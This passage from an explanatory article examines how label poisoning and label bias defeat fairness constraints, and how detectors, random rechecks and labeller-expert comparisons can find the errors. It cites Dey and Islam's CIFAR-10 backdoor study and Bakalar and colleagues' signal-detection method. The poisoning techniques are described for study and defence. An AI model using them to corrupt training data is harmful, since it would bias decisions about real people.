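Equal opportunity is harder to repair. Suppose a model finds 95% of the qualified people in both group A and group B, and the attacker adds a few false records that push A's apparent rate to 100%. To bring it back to 95%, the developer would have to find those records, which Blum and colleagues compare to finding a needle in a haystack. It may be easier to raise B's rate to 100%, which means accepting more unqualified people.

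For predictive parity, suppose A is so small that the attacker can copy every one of its records and give each copy the opposite label. On the corrupted data, at most half of the people any model accepts from A will appear qualified, and the constraint forces the model to have the same low proportion in B.

Blum and colleagues measure the loss over everyone, so a model can count as robust even if its decisions about a small group are close to random. They acknowledge that almost all the useful information about that group may be lost.

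Blum and Stangl's proof that an equal opportunity constraint can undo label bias does not apply here, because this attacker can add false positives.

### Features that never used the labels

In less extreme cases, a detector's success can depend on what it uses to compare records. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, studied an attack on CIFAR-10 that changes 3% of the training labels but not the images. The resulting model works almost normally, except that it misclassifies images from one class when they carry a pattern the attacker chose. Although the attack involves image classes rather than demographic groups, it shows how a detector can fail when the model it relies on has learned the errors.

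Dey and Islam's simplest test finds the 20 pictures most similar to each picture and counts how many have a different label from it. It measures similarity using features, the numbers that a neural network computes from a picture. They kept the test and the labels fixed and changed only the network that supplied the features. The table gives results for an attack on dogs and cats. Average precision is the precision averaged over all levels of recall, and random guessing would score 0.03.

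| Source of the features | AUROC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on the corrupted labels | 0.546 | 0.05 |
| DINOv2, a public image model trained without labels | 0.967 | 0.35 |
| Same network trained on correct labels, as a control | 0.995 | 0.86 |

The first network had learned the wrong labels, so its features for mislabelled dogs resembled those for cats. The control rules out the explanation that such a network simply has poor features for this test. DeCoLe failed for the same reason when all of A's errors were in one district.

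The middle row is another case of high AUROC with low precision. A stronger test, which compares each picture with the average picture of each class, did better. But to find 90% of the wrong labels among dogs and cats, it had to flag 3,432 pictures, of which 2,082 had correct labels. In an attack on trucks and deer, which look less alike, it flagged 1,419 pictures to find the same share, and only 69 of them had correct labels.

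Dey and Islam then deleted the flagged pictures and retrained the model. On dogs and cats, confident learning had a slightly higher AUROC than the class-average test (0.959 against 0.951). But when they deleted the same number of pictures with each method, the attack still worked 67% of the time after confident learning and 26% of the time after the class-average test. AUROC depends on the whole ranking, but only the top-ranked pictures are deleted, and confident learning was much less precise among those.

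Finding more of the wrong labels did not always help much. In one experiment, the attacker knew which test to expect. One defence found 45% of the changed labels and another found 28%, but the attack's success rates after retraining differed by only about two percentage points.

The evidence comes from one dataset and one kind of network. DINOv2 had also learned from web pictures much like those in CIFAR-10, and Dey and Islam warn that it may work less well on medical scans or satellite images. Comparing neighbours can also miss label bias, even when the features were learned without the labels. If everyone who labelled A's records was equally strict about the same borderline cases, similar people would have the same wrong label, and none would stand out from their neighbours.

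### Rechecking a random sample

Someone who can establish the true answers can settle what the recorded data cannot. Konstantinov and Lampert note that even a small trusted dataset can greatly improve a model trained on corrupted data. If a share w of the labels is wrong, the chance that a random sample of n labels contains at least one of them is

1 − (1 − w)ⁿ

The table shows how many labels a reviewer has to check for a 95% chance of encountering at least one error. The last row uses the detector from the start of this section.

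| Labels drawn at random from | 100 wrong labels | 20 wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 149 | 748 |
| Group A | 29 | 149 |
| Group A's negative labels | 20 | 92 |
| Group A's flagged labels | 3 | 10 |

Sampling only from group A cuts the work to about a fifth, because all the errors are there. Checking flagged labels is even quicker, but the detector chose those labels because they looked wrong, so measuring the flip rate still requires a random sample.

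It also requires a larger one. When 20 labels are wrong, a random sample of 149 people from A contains about 60 who are truly qualified, and about 3 of them have flipped labels. The estimate of α is then 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 14%. If a matching sample of 60 qualified people from B contained no errors, the difference between the groups could still easily be due to chance. The reviewer would know that A has some wrong labels but not that it has more than B.

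### Comparing labellers with experts

Checked answers can also help explain the errors. Bakalar and colleagues describe how Facebook compared its labellers' decisions with an expert's, using the example of posts that may break a rule against bullying. A labeller who misses more violations in posts from group A may be more lenient towards A, or A's posts may be harder to judge. The team separates these two explanations with signal detection theory, a model of decision making from psychology.

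In this model, each post gives the labeller an impression of some strength, and the labeller marks the post as a violation if the strength exceeds a threshold t. Impressions from harmless posts follow a bell curve centred on 0, and those from violations follow a bell curve of the same width centred on d′. A larger d′ means that violations are easier to recognise. Measured against the expert's answers, the labeller's error rates are α and β, and they determine both quantities:

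t = Φ⁻¹(1 − β)

d′ = t − Φ⁻¹(α)

Φ⁻¹(x) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share x of the area below it. If a share p of the posts are violations, a post exactly at the labeller's threshold has this probability of being one:

implied threshold = 1 / (1 + (1 − p)/p × exp(d′²/2 − t × d′))

A labeller with an implied threshold of 50% treats a missed violation and a wrongly marked post as equally bad. A labeller with a higher threshold wants stronger evidence before marking a post. The table shows two ways labellers could come to miss 32% of the violations in group A's posts, assuming that 40% of each group's posts are violations.

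| Posts from | α | β | d′ | Implied threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group B | 9% | 5% | 3.0 | 50% |
| Group A, if its posts are harder to judge | 32% | 15% | 1.5 | 50% |
| Group A, if labellers want stronger evidence | 32% | 0.6% | 3.0 | 93% |

Both versions of group A have label bias, since α is higher than in B, but they need different remedies. If labellers require stronger evidence for one group, Bakalar and colleagues suggest nudging the individuals responsible or, if the problem is widespread, reviewing the guidelines and how the company selects labellers. A low d′ is harder to interpret. The posts may be ambiguous, or labellers may be rushing through them because they care less about the group.

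Bakalar and colleagues prefer implied thresholds to raw error rates because easy cases distort the rates. Suppose that group A, in the second row, also published enough birthday greetings to double its number of harmless posts. No labeller would mistake the greetings for bullying, so β would halve to about 8%, even though labellers judged the difficult posts exactly as before. The implied threshold would change less, from 50% to 45%. It would still change because a mixture of obvious and ambiguous posts does not follow the two bell curves, a limitation that Bakalar and colleagues acknowledge.

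The method also works poorly when errors are rare. If β is zero, as it is in the example population, t is infinite and the implied threshold cannot be calculated. Small samples cause the same problem even when β is above zero. If the true β is 0.6%, a sample of 149 posts from group A would contain about 89 harmless ones, and more often than not the labellers would have marked none of them as violations.
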